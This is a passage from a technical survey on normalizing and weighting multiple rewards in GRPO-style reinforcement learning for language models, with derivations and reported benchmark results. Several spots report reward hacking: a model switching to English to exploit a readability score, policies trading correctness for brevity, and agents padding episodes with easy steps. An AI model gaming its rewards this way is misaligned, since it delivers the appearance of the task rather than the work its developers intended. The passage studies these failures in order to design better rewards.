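| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

GRPO uses only the summed rewards, so it gives the first three rollouts the same advantage. Normalizing each reward separately gives the first rollout a larger advantage because it earned the rarer reward. The standard deviation of r_1 is 0.43 and that of r_2 is 0.5, so one point of r_1 adds 2.3 to the advantage and one point of r_2 adds 2.

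In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for continuous rewards. They trained image-captioning models at Apple, scoring captions for accuracy, coverage and language. If the other rollouts in a group stay fixed, GRPO's advantage for a caption depends only on the sum of its scores, so GRPO cannot distinguish an accurate but incomplete caption from a complete but inaccurate one with the same total. They report that normalizing each score separately worked better than ordinary GRPO.

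Separate normalization recovers less than Liu and colleagues claim. They write that GDPO would produce nonzero advantages for three rollouts with r_1 = (1, 1, 0) and r_2 = (0, 0, 1), where every total is 1. With equal coefficients, the advantages are actually all zero, because the normalized streams are (0.71, 0.71, −1.41) and (−0.71, −0.71, 1.41). The same happens whenever two streams add up to a constant, because normalization makes each the negative of the other. Unequal coefficients would give nonzero advantages, and adding a third stream can too. For example, if r_1 = (1, 1, 0, 0), r_2 = (0, 0, 1, 0) and r_3 = (0, 0, 0, 1), every total is still 1, but the advantages are −0.15, −0.15, +0.15 and +0.15.

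*DVAO* (Jiang, Song et al., 2026) compares the average squared advantage when rewards are summed before normalization, as in GRPO, and when each reward is normalized before summing. GRPO gives an average of 1 for every group whose total reward varies. Normalizing two rewards separately, with coefficients of ½ and a correlation of ρ, gives an average of (1 + ρ)/2, which falls to zero when the rewards cancel exactly (ρ = −1). Separate normalization therefore gives more weight to prompts on which the two rewards agree and less to prompts on which they conflict.

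### Equal sums are equally good

Whether reward-signal collapse is an error depends on the objective. If the objective is r_1 + r_2, rollouts with equal sums are equally good and should get equal advantages. Liu and colleagues count the distinct advantage values each method can produce and treat a higher count as a more precise signal, but adding a random number to every reward would raise the count even further without making the signal more precise.

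Separate normalization changes the objective, because it replaces the developer's relative weighting of the rewards with one that depends on their variances for each prompt. This can reverse a ranking. Suppose that four of eight rollouts finish a chore, and the judge gives one of the failures 0.6 and the other seven rollouts 0.5. With coefficients of 1, the totals are 1.5 for each success and 0.6 for the favoured failure. After separate normalization, each success has an advantage of 0.62 and the favoured failure has 1.65, the highest in the group, because dividing by the small standard deviation of the judge's scores greatly magnifies the 0.1 difference between them. Multiplying the normalized judge score by λ = 0.1 restores the correct order, with 0.96 for each success and −0.74 for the favoured failure.

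Ichihara and colleagues prove that MO-GRPO preserves the order of preferences when the rewards are rescaled. Their result doesn't guarantee that the ranking agrees with the sum.

For binary rewards and large groups, a short derivation gives the new objective. Let p_k be the probability that the policy earns reward k on a given prompt. The normalized advantage is (r_k − p_k) / √(p_k(1 − p_k)). Since the average of r_k ∇ log π is ∇p_k and the average of ∇ log π is zero, the expected update from stream k is

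w_k ∇p_k / √(p_k(1 − p_k))

The derivative of 2 arcsin √p with respect to p is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so this update is exactly the gradient of w_k · 2 arcsin √p_k. Before any batch step, separate normalization therefore ascends

Σ_k w_k · 2 arcsin √p_k

averaged over prompts, where the plain policy gradient ascends Σ_k w_k p_k.

The arcsine curve is steep near 0 and 1 and flattest in the middle. Raising a success rate from 1% to 2% gains 0.083, while raising it from 50% to 51% gains 0.020. This extra emphasis on low success rates is usually useful for a sparse reward that the policy rarely earns. But the curve is symmetric, so going from 98% to 99% also gains 0.083. Under this objective, perfecting a format that is already almost always right can be worth more than solving additional problems of medium difficulty.

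Small groups weaken the effect. The slope of the curve grows without limit as p approaches 0, but most groups of G rollouts then contain no successes and contribute nothing. Averaged over the possible numbers of successes, the multiplier on ∇p is at most √(G − 1), or 2.65 for groups of eight. At a success rate of 5%, the multiplier for groups of eight is about 2.5, compared with 4.6 in the limit of large groups.

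For a continuous reward, the expected update is the gradient of the mean reward, scaled by 1/σ_k. Because σ_k can change independently of the mean, the updates may not follow the gradient of any fixed objective.

Normalizing each reward separately can still be reasonable, because the scale of a judge's score relative to other rewards is rarely worth preserving. But finer distinctions among rollouts are not necessarily an improvement, so evidence for the method has to come from how the trained models behave.

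### MO-GRPO: theory and translation

Ichihara and colleagues measure influence by the correlation between a reward and the advantage. In an infinitely large group, GRPO gives reward i a correlation of

(σ_i² + X_i) / (σ σ_i)

where σ is the standard deviation of the total reward and X_i is the sum of reward i's covariances with the others. If the rewards are uncorrelated, this is σ_i/σ, so the reward that varies most has the most influence. With MO-GRPO the correlation becomes

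(1 + Z_i) / √(K + Y)

where K is the number of rewards, Z_i the sum of reward i's correlations with the others, and Y the sum of all the Z_i. For uncorrelated rewards, every correlation is 1/√K. Two rewards always have equal correlations with the advantage, whatever their own correlation, because Z_1 and Z_2 are then the same number. This equality need not hold for three or more rewards.

Assuming an infinite group leaves out the main difficulty with a sparse reward, which is that every sample in a group can receive the same value. This never happens in an infinite group when the success rate is strictly between 0 and 1, because the group contains both successes and failures. The formulas also hold in finite groups if one uses the group's own statistics, but only when every reward varies within the group.

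The bandit experiment, in which the rewards had very different amounts of noise, had 50 actions and used eight samples per update. GRPO and mean-only normalization failed to learn the two less noisy rewards or learned them slowly, while MO-GRPO found a better policy faster. All three rewards have the same best action on average, so MO-GRPO did better by reducing the influence of noise, not by balancing competing goals. For a policy that picks actions at random, the spread in the summed reward from real differences between actions is about 0.3 times the spread from noise. Normalizing each reward separately raises this ratio to about 2.3. If only the noisiest reward had carried useful information, the same normalization would have reduced its influence.

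The translation experiments are closer to practical use. Three language models with about 3 billion parameters each learned to translate English into Japanese, and two of them also learned to translate it into Chinese. One reward was BLEURT, a learned measure of translation accuracy, and the other was a readability score. Readability varied more among rollouts and dominated training with GRPO. A Llama model trained with GRPO began to answer in English, because the Japanese readability formula gives very high scores to text without difficult Japanese words.

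GPT-4o-mini compared each trained model's translations with those of the same model before training. The table shows how often it preferred the trained model.

| Model and target language | GRPO | Mean-only | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina, Japanese | 66.0% | 68.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen, Japanese | 53.0% | 69.6% | 88.8% |
| Llama, Japanese | 35.6% | 42.6% | 68.8% |
| Qwen, Chinese | 53.9% | 62.4% | 68.1% |
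| Llama, Chinese | 33.2% | 28.3% | 71.7% |

MO-GRPO won every comparison, and two follow-up tests help explain why. In the Llama runs for Chinese, 69% of GRPO's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 6% of MO-GRPO's. Ichihara and colleagues then added a large penalty for the wrong language, which cut these figures to 1.2% and 0.6%. Repairing the faulty reward closed most of the gap between the methods, with preference rates of 71.5% for GRPO and 74.0% for MO-GRPO.

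In the other test, they estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation once from older translation data and kept those values fixed. Neither this version nor MO-GRPO showed reward hacking, and MO-GRPO was only slightly better. They conclude that giving each reward a reasonable scale matters more than recomputing the scale in every group. Using a fixed scale amounts to choosing different coefficients, and it does not magnify small differences in a nearly uniform group. But estimating the scale requires data that resemble the training prompts, and they found that the statistics differed between translation datasets.

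A test on general instructions used two conflicting rewards. One came from a model that tends to score long answers higher, and the other favoured answers close to a reference length. GRPO raised the first while lowering the second. MO-GRPO barely changed a Qwen model's scores, which went from 5.55 to 5.51 on the first reward and from 0.42 to 0.44 on the second. Ichihara and colleagues regard this as the right outcome when both rewards matter. The same result would also be expected if two opposed reward signals of equal size mostly cancelled and the policy learned little from either.

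### GDPO: tools, mathematics and code

Liu and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5 models to call external tools. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, depending on how well the tool names, parameter names and values matched a reference. The format reward was 1 if all required parts appeared in the right order and 0 otherwise. Training lasted 100 steps with four rollouts per prompt. The table shows averages over five runs on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use.

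| Model | Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B | Mean-only | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B | Before training | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3B | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO's advantage over GRPO is consistent but small next to the gain that either method makes over the starting model.

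The mathematics experiments used two binary rewards, one for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The starting models had already learned to reason at length and exceeded this limit on most problems from AIME, a difficult competition. The next table shows accuracy on AIME, with the percentage of responses over the limit in brackets.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
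| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

Liu and colleagues highlight a gain of 6.3 points over GRPO for the smallest model. With GDPO, that model roughly matched its accuracy before training, while the two larger models lost some accuracy. On AIME, training made answers much shorter with little or moderate loss of accuracy, and the loss was smaller with GDPO than with GRPO.

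GDPO had fewer responses over the limit than GRPO in all 15 comparisons, which covered five mathematics tests on each of three models. Its accuracy was higher in ten comparisons, lower in four, and tied in one. Five of the ten wins were on the smallest model, where GRPO also became unstable. GRPO's correctness reward on that model declined after about 400 steps, while GDPO's kept rising. Each accuracy is an average over 16 samples per question, but Liu and colleagues report repeated training runs only for tool calling, so the run-to-run variation in mathematics is unknown.

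For programming, they trained the 7B model with one reward for the fraction of test cases passed and another for short programs that passed all of them. GDPO passed 1.1 to 3.3 points more of the test cases than GRPO on all four benchmarks, with similar lengths. They then added a third reward for code that ran without errors. With all three rewards, pass rates were nearly the same under both methods, but GDPO's rate of overlong responses was 2.7 to 4.1 points lower and its rate of bugs was 0.7 to 2.0 points lower.

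### Why mean-only normalization lost the format

In the tool-calling results, the correct-format rate was 0% under mean-only normalization. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that removing the standard deviation can make training unstable, but the reward ranges suggest a simpler explanation.

The correctness reward could vary by 6 points and the format reward by 1. Their largest possible standard deviations are 3 and 0.5, so format would account for less than 3% of the variance of the sum if the two were uncorrelated. Ordinary GRPO adds the same two rewards with the same coefficients and still reached 76%, so the ranges alone can't explain the difference in results, which comes from how each method compares groups.

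In one group of four rollouts, correctness is equal and only one rollout has the right format. In another, two rollouts score 3 for correctness, two score −3, and format is equal. GRPO gives both groups the same total squared advantage, while mean-only normalization gives the correctness group 48 times as much as the format group. With GRPO, the policy can therefore learn the format from groups in which correctness does not vary, whereas those groups have little influence on the policy under mean-only normalization.

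A weak format reward does not explain why the rate of correct formatting fell from 4.7% to zero, since it should have left the rate roughly unchanged. Perhaps outputs that skipped some required part tended to earn higher correctness scores, and the format reward was too small to offset this advantage. Rescaling correctness to a range of 0 to 1 would have tested whether the reward ranges caused the result, but Liu and colleagues do not report such a run.

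Mean-only normalization keeps small rewards small. This fixed training in the Dark Room study, where the small reward was harmful, but here the developers wanted the policy to learn the small reward. To make a mean-only run follow such a reward, they have to raise its coefficient.

### Results that disagree

Jiang and colleagues at Alibaba tested GDPO as a baseline for their own method. They also tested a version that normalizes each reward separately but has no batch step, much like MO-GRPO. All rewards lay between 0 and 1 and had equal coefficients. In the mathematics runs, the rewards were for correct answers and for responses within 4,000 tokens. In the tool-use runs, they were for correctness and format. The table gives average accuracy.

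| Task and model | Before training | Sum, then normalize | Separate, no batch step | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4B | 25.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 13.4% |
| Mathematics, 8B | 33.3% | 46.3% | 45.4% | 14.7% |
| Tool use, 3B | 36.1% | 51.0% | 53.5% | 52.7% |
| Tool use, 7B | 47.8% | 58.4% | 44.3% | 60.1% |

In mathematics, GDPO ended far below the untrained models. Its responses stayed within the length limit 98% to 100% of the time, so the policies seem to have learned to give short answers at the expense of correct ones. The version without the batch step avoided this problem but did no better than ordinary GRPO applied to the summed rewards. For the 7B model on tool use, however, the version without the batch step fell below the starting model, while GDPO did well.

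Liu and colleagues found in an ablation that runs without the batch step occasionally failed to converge. The 7B tool-use result agrees with this, but the mathematics results contradict it. Like any whitening, the batch step cannot increase the length reward's relative weight within a batch, but it changes how much each batch counts. That might destabilize training, but Jiang and colleagues do not investigate the cause.

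The two teams' mathematics experiments also differed in ways that could matter. Jiang and colleagues started from base models whose responses met the length limit at least 90% of the time on average, so the models had little left to learn about length. Liu and colleagues started from models that usually exceeded the limit on hard problems, and they used dynamic sampling, which discards uniform groups. Neither team reports repeated mathematics runs, and Jiang and colleagues had no particular incentive to tune a competing method. Their results are a good reason to test the batch step on one's own task, but they don't show that it is harmful in general.

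Verma (2026), an independent practitioner, reports four more failures in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a record of "What Broke & Why". He trained a 4B model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The reward had five parts: answer quality, grounding in the retrieved text, cost, redundancy and a penalty on actions. He tried four variants that normalized each part within the group before combining them, and none beat a baseline that summed the parts first.

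Verma also calls his method GDPO, but he notes that the name refers to his own decomposition, not NVIDIA's algorithm, so his runs do not replicate that algorithm. He gives no measured scores for the first two variants, and the third ran out of memory at about step 213 without learning. Later variants also changed the reward. The baseline had a further advantage because it rewarded good behaviour only when the answer was correct and used a separate technique to keep the policy's outputs from becoming too uniform.

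Verma blames correlation among the rewards. An agent that searches thoroughly tends to ground its answers well but also to incur higher costs, so the normalized streams partly cancel. This is consistent with the algebra for negatively correlated streams, though positively correlated ones would reinforce each other. Verma also says the signal for correct answers became diluted, which can happen without correlation. With five uncorrelated streams, equal coefficients and no uniform groups, separate normalization gives answer quality a fifth of the variance. Its share is smaller if that stream is sparse and uniform in most groups, and each additional dense reward reduces it further.

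## Weights that follow variance or saturation, and rewards made conditional

Separate normalization gives each reward stream the same variance in every group where it varies, so the coefficients should directly control each stream's influence. Liu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with the 7B DeepSeek-R1 model, keeping the correctness reward's coefficient at 1 and trying four different coefficients for the length reward. The table shows accuracy on AIME, with the percentage of responses over the 4,000-token limit in brackets.

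| Length coefficient | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| 0.75 | 51.2% (2.5%) | 54.4% (1.5%) |
| 0.5 | 52.1% (2.3%) | 53.8% (0.8%) |
| 0.25 | 53.3% (4.9%) | 54.7% (3.9%) |

Before training, 85.6% of responses exceeded the limit. Halving the coefficient hardly changed how often the trained models exceeded it. The rate rose clearly only at a coefficient of 0.25, where it was still below 5%.

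### Ease of improvement

Liu and colleagues attribute this to a difference in difficulty between the rewards. Keeping an answer short is much easier than getting it right, and they argue that a model will optimize the easier reward almost regardless of the coefficients. When they trained the 1.5B model with equal coefficients, the length reward came close to its maximum within about 100 steps under both methods, while correctness fell at first.

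A reward is easy if one small change to the policy raises it on many prompts at once, which is different from having high variance. Learning to stop sooner helps the policy meet the length limit on nearly every problem, but learning to solve one problem may do little for the next. GDPO had already equalized the variances in groups where both rewards varied, and length still improved first. Variance may explain part of this, because answers in a group can differ in length even when all of them are wrong.

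Suppose a batch has 100 prompts, and the length and correctness rewards each contribute a gradient of norm 1 per prompt. If the length gradients all point the same way, their sum has norm 100. If the correctness gradients are at right angles to one another, their sum has norm 10. The total length gradient is then ten times as large as the total correctness gradient, even though the two rewards have equal shares of the variance. If the length reward is given a coefficient of 0.5, its gradient is still five times as large.

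The size of the rewards could also explain the sweep, without any difference in difficulty. With both coefficients at 1, a short wrong answer gets the same reward as a long correct one, so exceeding the limit never increases the expected reward. With the length coefficient at 0.5, exceeding the limit increases it only if the extra tokens raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 50 percentage points, and at 0.25 by more than 25. Extra tokens probably help that much on few problems, since the model lost only a few points of AIME accuracy when it learned to be brief. This calculation applies to the summed reward. Under GDPO, the trade-off between correctness and length also depends on each group's variances.

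Ease better explains the order in which the rewards improved, while the exchange rate better explains where training ended. The sweep cannot separate these two explanations, but they call for different remedies. If ease is the problem, the length reward needs less influence early in training, but if it is the exchange rate, the reward itself is wrong and needs to be changed.

### DVAO: weights proportional to spread

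Several methods published in 2026 adjust the weights during training. Jiang and colleagues start from the premise that a reward with a large spread within a group carries a strong learning signal, while one with a small spread is mostly noise. Their method, dynamic variance-adaptive advantage optimization (DVAO), first normalizes each reward separately, as GDPO does. It then replaces each coefficient w_k with

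w̃_k = w_k σ_k / Σ_l w_l σ_l

where σ_k is the standard deviation of reward k within the group. The new weights sum to 1, and the advantage of rollout i is Σ_k w̃_k A_{k,i}.

Multiplying the normalized advantage A_{k,i} by σ_k undoes the normalization:

A_i = Σ_k w_k (r_{k,i} − r̄_k) / Σ_l w_l σ_l = (R_i − R̄) / Σ_l w_l σ_l

The numerator is the same as in GRPO, but GRPO divides by σ_R, the standard deviation of the summed reward. Within a group, the streams therefore have the same relative weights as if the developer had added the rewards. Jiang and colleagues use this identity to prove that DVAO's advantages are never larger than GRPO's.

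The denominators differ most when rewards conflict. If two rewards have equal weighted standard deviations and a correlation of −0.9, they mostly cancel, and σ_R is small. GRPO divides by σ_R, which magnifies what remains, while DVAO's advantages are 22% as large as GRPO's. The smaller advantages may well make training more stable.

In a uniform group, however, the sparse reward has a standard deviation of zero, and DVAO gives

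A_i = λ (r_{d,i} − r̄_d) / (λσ_d) = (r_{d,i} − r̄_d) / σ_d

The dense coefficient cancels, as in GRPO. DVAO also shrinks advantages only in mixed groups, which gives uniform groups more relative weight. In the earlier example with a 5% success rate and groups of eight, the dense reward's share of squared advantage under GRPO was 75%, 66% and 66% for λ of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. Under DVAO it would be 84%, 69% and 67%.

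DVAO nevertheless did well in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. The table compares it with GRPO applied to an equally weighted sum of the rewards. The figures in brackets are the rates at which responses met the length limit in mathematics or the required format in tool use.

| Task and model | Sum, then normalize | DVAO |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4B | 39.0% (96.4%) | 42.2% (99.9%) |
| Mathematics, 8B | 46.3% (98.7%) | 47.5% (99.9%) |
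| Tool use, 3B | 51.0% (60.5%) | 56.7% (76.7%) |
| Tool use, 7B | 58.4% (76.4%) | 63.0% (79.2%) |

These gains come from the different weighting of prompts, the smaller updates, or chance. They cannot come from giving one reward more weight than another within a group, because the numerators are identical. The results are for a single trained model per method. When trained on accuracy alone, the 8B model scored 52.6%, well above DVAO, but only 63.5% of its responses met the length limit.

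### Does high variance mean a strong signal?

High variance can also be pure noise, as with the coin-flip judge. Jiang and colleagues warn that DVAO may therefore give more weight to a badly designed reward.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, tested this by corrupting the length reward while training a 3B model on mathematics. They set the reward to zero for a fixed fraction of responses, regardless of length. With 10% corrupted, no method lost more than 0.4 points of correctness compared with a clean run. With 30% corrupted, GDPO lost 5.9 points and DVAO lost 10.2, roughly its entire gain from reinforcement learning. Each result with corrupted rewards comes from one run.

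Groups with uniform correctness rewards may explain why DVAO lost more. Suppose that correctness is uniform in half the groups and the corrupted length reward varies in all of them. Suppose also that, where both vary, they are uncorrelated and have equal standard deviations. With equal coefficients, correctness then accounts for a third of the total squared advantage under GDPO and a sixth under DVAO. The rest comes from the length reward, which the corruption has made largely random.

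### SA-MRPO: discounting a reward that is nearly satisfied

Wang and colleagues propose a different signal for the weights, the distance between a reward's average and its maximum. Let m_k be the mean of reward k over the batch. Its saturation is

s_k = (m_k − min_k) / (max_k − min_k)

where min_k and max_k are the lowest and highest values the reward can take. Their method, SA-MRPO, normalizes each reward separately and multiplies the result by

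w̃_k = w_k (1 − s_k)^η

It then sums the streams and normalizes over the batch, as GDPO does. The exponent η sets the strength of the discount, and η = 0 gives GDPO.

For example, a length reward might have a mean of 0.95 and a correctness reward a mean of 0.4, where both range from 0 to 1 and have a coefficient of 1. On a hard problem, one rollout gives a short wrong answer, with a normalized advantage of +1.5 for length and −0.5 for correctness. GDPO adds these to get +1, so the wrong answer becomes more likely. With η = 1, SA-MRPO multiplies the length advantage by 0.05 and the correctness advantage by 0.6, and the total becomes −0.225.

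Wang and colleagues prove exactly when such a reversal happens. Let reward 1 be the more saturated, and let a rollout have a positive advantage A_1 on it and a negative advantage A_2 on the other. If the total is positive without the discount, it becomes negative once

η > ln( w_1 A_1 / (w_2 |A_2|) ) / ln( (1 − s_2) / (1 − s_1) )

In the example this threshold is ln 3 / ln 12, or about 0.44. The final division by the batch standard deviation does not affect the sign.

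SA-MRPO had higher accuracy than GDPO in 12 of 15 mathematics comparisons, which covered three configurations of models and rewards on five tests. The largest gain was on AIME, where a 7B model's accuracy rose from 11.5% to 16.5%, a difference of one and a half of the test's 30 problems. Each configuration had only one training run. SA-MRPO's responses exceeded the length limit more often than GDPO's in 10 of the 15 comparisons, though never more than 1.7% of the time. In programming, the pass rate rose by 0.6 to 2.3 points on three of four benchmarks and fell on the fourth.

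### The discount and the rarely earned reward

The discount works well at first for a reward that the policy seldom earns. Suppose the household agent succeeds 5% of the time and the judge's average score is 0.7. With coefficients of 1 and η = 1, the final check has a weight of 0.95 and the judge has a weight of 0.3. In groups of eight with uncorrelated rewards, these weights raise the check's share of squared advantage from 25% to 77%.

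If the agent improves until it succeeds 90% of the time while the judge's average stays at 0.7, the check's weight falls to 0.1. Its share is then 6%, compared with 36% at equal weights. The update now mostly follows the less trusted reward because the agent has learned to satisfy the trusted one. The judge might never score anything above 0.7, which would leave the agent nothing more to gain from it. Wang and colleagues note that the unrealized part of a reward's range may not be achievable. A developer could discount only the judge, which would give the check an 86% share.

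The discount also doesn't help in a batch with no successes, because batch normalization scales the judge's advantages back up to full size, as in GDPO.

Corruption lowers the mean reward, which keeps the weight too high. If 30% of length rewards are zero by mistake, the average cannot exceed 0.7, even when every response is short. With η = 0.75, the length weight stays at 0.41 or higher, whereas an uncorrupted average of 0.95 would reduce it to 0.11. In the corruption test, SA-MRPO still lost only 2.1 points with η = 0.75 and 2.7 with η = 0.25, probably because even a weak discount left the corrupted reward with less influence than it had under GDPO.

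A reward's mean also does not measure its spread. In the earlier group with four successes and four failures, separate normalization ranked a failure first because the judge gave it 0.6 and everything else 0.5. If the whole batch looked like this, SA-MRPO would do the same, because the judge's average of about 0.51 counts as no more saturated than a success rate of 50%.

### SAW: spread relative to the mean

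*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) handles this example by weighting each reward in proportion to its coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation over the batch divided by the mean. The coefficient is 0.06 for the judge and 1 for the check, so the check gets about 15 times the weight, and the favoured failure gets a negative advantage. With GRPO, SAW multiplies the raw rewards by these weights, so the weights still cancel in uniform groups. With GDPO, it multiplies the normalized advantages by them.

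For a reward of 1 or 0 with success rate p, the coefficient of variation is √((1 − p)/p), which is 7 at a success rate of 2% and 0.14 at 98%. SAW therefore strongly favours rare successes, but it recomputes the weights for each batch. If the judge's scores have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the check has no weight in a batch without a success, but it has about 110 times the judge's weight in a batch with one success in 1,024 rollouts.

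Adding a constant to a reward changes its coefficient of variation but not which rollouts are better. He et al. list this as a limitation, and they shift rewards that can be negative so that the lowest possible value is about zero.

SAW's measured gains were small. In tool calling, it raised accuracy over GDPO from 33.8% to 34.0% for a 1.5B model and from 35.6% to 36.6% for a 3B model. For summaries scored out of 20, it raised the total from 18.80 to 19.07. These are averages over four evaluations, and He and colleagues do not report repeated training runs. SAW added less than 3% to training time, while a competing method that sets the weights by comparing gradients added 159% to 189%.

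In the tool-calling run, the correctness reward levelled off before the format reward did, so SAW shifted weight toward format. Like SA-MRPO, SAW gives more weight to whichever reward the policy has learned least, whether or not that reward matters most to the developer.

### GD²PO: discarding rollouts on which rewards disagree

Instead of changing the weights of the rewards, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD²PO*, drop individual rollouts. After separate normalization, their stricter rule removes any rollout that has a positive advantage on one reward and a negative advantage on another. A milder rule keeps a rollout if enough of its advantage survives the addition:

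|Σ_k w_k A_k| / Σ_k |w_k A_k| > τ

With advantages of +1.2 and −0.8 and equal coefficients, the ratio is 0.4/2 = 0.2, below the threshold of 0.8 used in most experiments. Both versions then multiply each prompt's remaining advantages by the fraction of rollouts kept.

The stricter rule is a poor fit for a trusted sparse reward paired with an easily computed dense one. It depends only on signs, so it drops a successful rollout with a slightly below-average judge score even if the judge's coefficient is 0.01. It also treats an advantage of zero as neutral. When every rollout in a group fails, the sparse advantages are all zero, so nothing conflicts with the judge and the whole group stays, while mixed groups lose rollouts and influence on the update. The milder rule takes the coefficients into account and would keep the successful rollout unless its advantage from the sparse reward were tiny.

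In tool calling with rewards for correctness and length, the stricter rule improved accuracy over the better of GRPO and GDPO by 1.3 to 1.7 points on three models. Its standard deviations over five runs were 1.6 to 5.0 points, so the individual differences could be due to chance.

### A comparison of the methods

Wang and colleagues also trained a 7B reasoning model with each of these methods, running each method two or three times. They rewarded correctness and brevity. The brevity reward was full for responses up to 1,024 tokens and zero beyond 2,048. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics tests, with the standard deviation across runs.

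| Method | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GDPO | 42.6 ± 1.0% | 487 |
| DVAO | 40.0 ± 2.2% | 508 |
| GD²PO, stricter rule | 39.5 ± 0.8% | 478 |
| SAW | 47.4 ± 1.7% | 855 |
| SA-MRPO, η = 0.75 | 49.9 ± 2.1% | 856 |

DVAO and GD²PO did no better than GDPO here, contrary to the results in their own papers. SAW and SA-MRPO were clearly more accurate, but their responses were also about 75% longer. Both methods reduce the weight of the length reward once responses are short. A smaller fixed coefficient might have had a similar effect, but Wang and colleagues did not include GDPO with one. At equal length, the difference between SA-MRPO and SAW is about as large as the variation between runs.

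### Rewards that count only on success

A conditional reward changes what the policy can earn instead of how much each stream counts. If r_s is the hard reward and r_d the easy one, the conditional version of the easy reward is

r̃_d = r_d if r_s ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

for some threshold t. Liu and colleagues applied this to their length reward, so that only correct answers could earn it, and repeated the sweep. The table again shows accuracy on AIME and the percentage of responses over the limit.

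| Length coefficient | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.3% (29.2%) | 57.7% (12.3%) |
| 0.75 | 55.5% (38.3%) | 56.0% (31.9%) |
| 0.5 | 56.5% (43.8%) | 57.7% (32.1%) |
| 0.25 | 56.8% (51.2%) | 57.7% (32.8%) |

Many more responses now exceeded the limit, but accuracy rose in every row. With GDPO, the model scored higher than the 55.4% it had scored before training. The coefficient also had a clearer effect, although with GDPO on AIME nearly all of the change came between coefficients of 1 and 0.75. Averaged over five mathematics tests, GDPO led GRPO by 2.1 points at a coefficient of 1 and by 0.6 points at 0.25.

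The relative sizes of the rewards explain much of this. With a coefficient of 1, a short correct answer now earns 2, a long correct answer 1, and any wrong answer 0. Exceeding the limit raises the expected reward whenever it more than doubles the chance of being right. That is common on hard problems but impossible on problems the model usually solves. The models exceeded the limit mostly on the hardest test. With GDPO and a coefficient of 1, the rate was 12.3% on AIME and 1.4% on MATH, an easier test.

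A correct answer now scores higher than every wrong answer in its group, whatever the coefficient, even after separate normalization. A long correct answer and a wrong answer have the same conditional length reward, so they differ only in correctness. A judge's score that is never negative can be made conditional in the same way, and a failed answer that the judge favours could then no longer rank above a successful one.

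As with the brevity reward discussed earlier, conditioning keeps the dense reward from dominating groups where every rollout fails, but not groups where every rollout succeeds.

A conditional dense reward gives no guidance until the policy meets the condition. This does no harm with a length limit, since a short wrong answer is of no use. But the household agent's developer added the judge partly to help the agent reach its first success. At a 5% success rate, about two thirds of groups of eight contain no success, so a conditional judge contributes nothing to them, and an agent that never succeeds learns nothing from either reward.

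A lower threshold can recover some of this guidance when the hard reward has intermediate values. A programming task could count the easy reward once half the tests pass, and the household check could give partial reward for a clean mug on the wrong shelf. A strict pass-or-fail check has no intermediate values, so the developer has to choose between a judge that can mislead the agent on failed attempts and one that cannot help with them.

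## Per-step dense rewards against a single final reward

The household agent's judge scores every step, while the final check gives one reward per episode. The judge's influence therefore also depends on how many steps an episode has, how their scores correlate, and which steps the algorithm compares.

### How rewards add up over an episode

Suppose each step's score has a standard deviation of s, and any two steps in an episode have a correlation of ρ. Over T steps, the variance of the total is

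s² [T + T(T − 1)ρ]

If each step's reward has standard deviation s, the judge's total over T steps has standard deviation s√T when the steps are independent and sT when they are fully correlated. The table uses s = 0.05 and T = 50. The final check gives a reward of 1 for a success, which happens 5% of the time, so its standard deviation is 0.22. Both coefficients are 1, and the judge's total is uncorrelated with success.

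| Correlation between steps | Standard deviation of the judge's total | Judge's share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 72% |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 94% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 99% |

On a single step, the judge's scores vary less than a quarter as much as the final reward, but over the whole episode the judge has more influence in every row. In practice, the judge's scores on different steps are likely to be somewhat correlated, because a judge that penalizes an agent's style will mark down all its steps.

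When every token gets a reward, T can be in the thousands. PRIME, a method that learns its dense reward from outcome labels alone, scores each token by the log of the ratio between the probabilities that a trained model and a reference model assign to it. If such scores were independent and had a standard deviation of only 0.005, the sum of 2,000 of them would have a standard deviation of about 0.22, the same as the final check's.

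The balance also shifts within an episode, because the return at each step includes only the rewards still to come. If the scores are independent, the final check accounts for 28% of the return's variance at the first of 50 steps, half with 19 steps left, and 95% at the last step. The training signal therefore comes mostly from the judge for early actions and mostly from the final check for late ones.

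Discounting strengthens this pattern. With γ = 0.95, a reward at step 50 contributes 8% of its value to the return from the first step, and the final check's share at that first step falls from 28% to about 1%.

Episodes that differ in length add another source of variance. If the average score per step is m, and length is unrelated to the scores, the variance of the judge's total is

E[T] s² + m² Var(T)

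If a judge's step scores average 0.5 and attempt lengths have a standard deviation of 10 steps, differences in length alone give the summed score a standard deviation of 5. The sum then mostly rewards long attempts, regardless of how the judge scores their steps. Averaging the scores removes this effect, although an agent can still raise its average by adding easy steps.

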